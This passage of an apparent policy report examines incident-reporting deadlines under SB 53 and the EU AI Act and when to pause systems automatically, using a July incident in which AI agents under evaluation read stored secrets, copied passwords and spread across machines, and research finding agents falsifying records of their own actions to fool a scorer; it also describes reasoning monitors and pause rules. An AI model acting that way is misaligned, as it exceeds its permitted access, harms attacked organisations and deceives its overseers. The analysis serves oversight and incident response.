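Laws set deadlines for reporting some AI incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable models, took effect on January 1, 2026. Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific deadlines to the Act's general duty to report.

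| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | a serious incident | "without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware |
| EU code of practice | serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |

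The Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Providers have 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements by more than a year.

Neither law clearly covered the July incident. Most categories of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody reported any of these. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to falsify records of their own actions, though mainly to fool an automated scorer. The EU Act largely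 exempts research on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking.

Even if both laws had applied, their deadlines would not have sped up the response. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after finding the connection, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days after it ended. The longest delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not limit that period. Such a deadline may even give a careless company a reason not to investigate closely.

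Incident reports can also help people outside the company that was attacked. A regulator that receives reports of two related attacks can connect them if both contain enough detail. Very short deadlines make this harder, because a company may not yet know who attacked it or what was taken. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report would reduce this conflict between speed and accuracy.

### When to shut a system down automatically

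A company can avoid waiting for confirmation by letting software contain a suspected attack at once. OpenAI has moved partway towards this. Its monitors of agents' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the paged staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

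On June 27 the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run like that should stop unless responders can show that the alert is a mistake. If the rule had applied to the security alert on July 19, OpenAI would have paused the evaluation by about 13:00 UTC, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

The cost is that healthy systems also stop. OpenAI said in its July statement that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Whether an automatic pause is worthwhile depends on the chance p that an alert is real, the harm H that waiting would allow if it is, and the cost C of pausing a healthy system. On average, pausing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

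p > C ÷ (C + H)

| System | Cost of a needless pause | Harm from waiting during a real attack | Pause if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation | $10,000 | $1 million | 1% |
| Payment system | $500,000 | $1 million | 33% |

These amounts are invented, but they show why one rule won't suit every system. In the earlier false alarm example, about one alarm in six was real, enough to justify pausing the evaluation but not the payment system. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, about half of the alarms would be real, and an automatic pause would make sense for both. A more accurate detector can therefore speed up the response, because the company no longer has to wait for a person to confirm each alarm.

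Some measures cost much less than a full shutdown. Software can disconnect one machine, cancel one password or block new connections to the internet, and a person can undo the step if the alarm was false. Lowering C lets a company act on weaker evidence. If disconnecting a single payment server cost $10,000 and would contain the attack just as well, the threshold would fall from 33% to 1%. But the agents in July had copied passwords and spread across many machines, so disconnecting one machine late in the attack would have achieved little.

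Automatic containment has its own risks. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can cause one deliberately, and for a hospital or a power company the shutdown may do more harm than the break-in. Acting on the first sign can also warn a spy, who may then hide in a part of the network that the defenders haven't examined. If the spy has already been there for four months, a team may do better to spend another day finding every point of access and then close them all at once, but a day is too long to wait when agents can take over several groups of machines in 13 hours.
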